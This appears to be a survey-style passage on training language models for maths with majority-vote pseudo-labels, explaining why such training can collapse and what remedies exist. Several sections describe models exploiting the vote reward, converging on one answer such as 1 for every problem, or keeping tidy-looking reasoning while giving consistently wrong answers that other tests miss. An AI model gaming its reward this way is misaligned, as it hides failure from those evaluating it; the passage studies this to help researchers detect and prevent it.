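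### Majority vote as a reward

Reinforcement learning on maths problems usually rewards a model when its final answer matches the known answer. Test-time reinforcement learning replaces the known answer with a vote among the model's own answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, took the most common one as the pseudo-label, and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it and 0 to the rest.

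Voting can help because correct answers tend to match, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time, the vote will almost always be right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without their answers. The accuracy of its single answers to those same questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

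If a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, majority voting lowers its accuracy. Suppose it gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote among three answers is right 35% of the time, and a vote among 64 only about 5%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random variation in the vote from errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong. More samples reduce the random variation but can't reveal that the most common answer is wrong. The paper concludes that detecting this second kind of error generally requires outside supervision.

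Voting may also contribute little to some of the published gains. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that models can improve from meaningless rewards, or because the test questions appeared in their pretraining data. Wen and colleagues single out the Qwen models for this problem. Llama 3.1 8B also improved in Zuo and colleagues' tests, but only from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME.

### How the model drifts from many answers to one

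The vote reinforces whichever answer is most common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of that answer converges to 1 under this kind of reward, whether or not it is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, assuming that the most common answer never changes during training.

The way many training algorithms scale rewards also suppresses minority answers. GRPO, the algorithm that Zuo and colleagues used, subtracts the average reward for a question and divides by the standard deviation. If a share *v* of the answers agrees with the majority, each of those answers scores √((1−*v*)/*v*), and each of the others scores −√(*v*/(1−*v*)). At *v* = 0.5 the scores are 1 and −1, but at *v* = 0.9 they are 0.33 and −3. If 63 of 64 answers agree on a mistake, the one correct answer scores about −7.9. *JURY-RL* (2026)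 identifies this as a cause of collapse. Once all the answers agree, they get the same reward, and the vote provides no signal for further change.

If training on one question didn't affect the others, this process would make the model settle on the answer it initially gave most often to each question, and different questions would keep different answers. But training on one question changes the weights used for all of them. At first this helps. In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, even the accuracy of the majority vote rose during training, so the model was doing more than reinforcing its most common initial answers. Sharing weights also allows a much simpler solution, in which the model gives the same answer to every question.

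Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 answers per problem. Accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model's agreement with itself jumped towards its maximum. If no problem came up twice, the model had seen only about 37% to 55% of the data at the peak, so repetition can't explain the decline.

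After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent words and the final answer 1, the language-model counterpart of reading every digit as 0. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO.

Collapsed output can still look mostly sensible. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models whose reasoning stayed largely orderly, but which consistently gave the same kind of wrong final answer to get the reward. Their scores on coding and general knowledge barely changed, so tests on other subjects wouldn't have revealed the problem.

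The collapse is common but depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority voting on several combinations of small models and subjects. Under long training, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths-specialised model, remained stable, and only on maths problems. This fits the idea that prior knowledge protects a model as long as its majority answers are mostly right. That idea also explains why collapse can come later in language models than with digits.

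Even so, the vote itself does not favour the correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, ways to assign one answer to each of the 30 questions. Each earns the full reward if the model gives it consistently. Unlike equations that share digits, the votes on different questions do not constrain one another.

### Remedies for majority-vote training

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest is to stop training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with true answers and stopped when accuracy on these problems peaked. Accuracy on all the other tests peaked at nearly the same step. This method requires some labels, but far fewer than ordinary training does.

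The second remedy is to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep them as fixed pseudo-labels. Training was then much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Fixed labels remove the incentive to collapse, because a model that always answers 1 earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. But the labels also keep the original model's mistakes, even if the model later improves enough to produce better votes.

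The third is to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which can be selected without labels by taking those with the largest majorities. Neither Qwen model collapsed on these problems within the original training budget, although Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still cause it. Agreement rose to about 0.9 almost immediately, so collapsing could add little reward. Training on the 30 AIME 2024 questions was also stable, probably because the model soon settled on an answer to each question and the learning signal disappeared.

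*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studied why larger data sets make collapse worse. It attributes the failure to a direction of change that all the questions share, so that an update on one pushes the answers to the others the same way. Designing the output layer to remove this shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring the direction brought the collapse back. Balancing only how often each answer occurred moved the network's instability to another shared pattern, and accuracy still fell. Balance is therefore a weaker remedy here than it is, in theory, for unlabelled addition. The theory's predictions matched the outcomes no more often than predicting collapse every time.

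Other remedies take the pseudo-label from a second model. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses two models that label each other's answers, in the simplified case of one right and one wrong answer. Each model improves if the other's vote is usually right, but both get worse if both favour the wrong answer. Using a second model keeps a model from confirming its own mistakes, but the two could still agree perfectly by always answering 1.

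Most of the remaining methods try to improve the vote, for example by ignoring questions the model is uncertain about. *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that nearly all of these methods still depend on how often the model produces each answer. Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when a vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it addresses only random variation in the vote.

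*JURY-RL* uses the vote only to propose an answer, and uses a proof to determine whether the model gets the reward for it. A model that always answers 1 would win every vote but fail most of the proofs. Someone has to supply a proof checker, and the method can confirm an answer only when the question is precise enough to have a proof.
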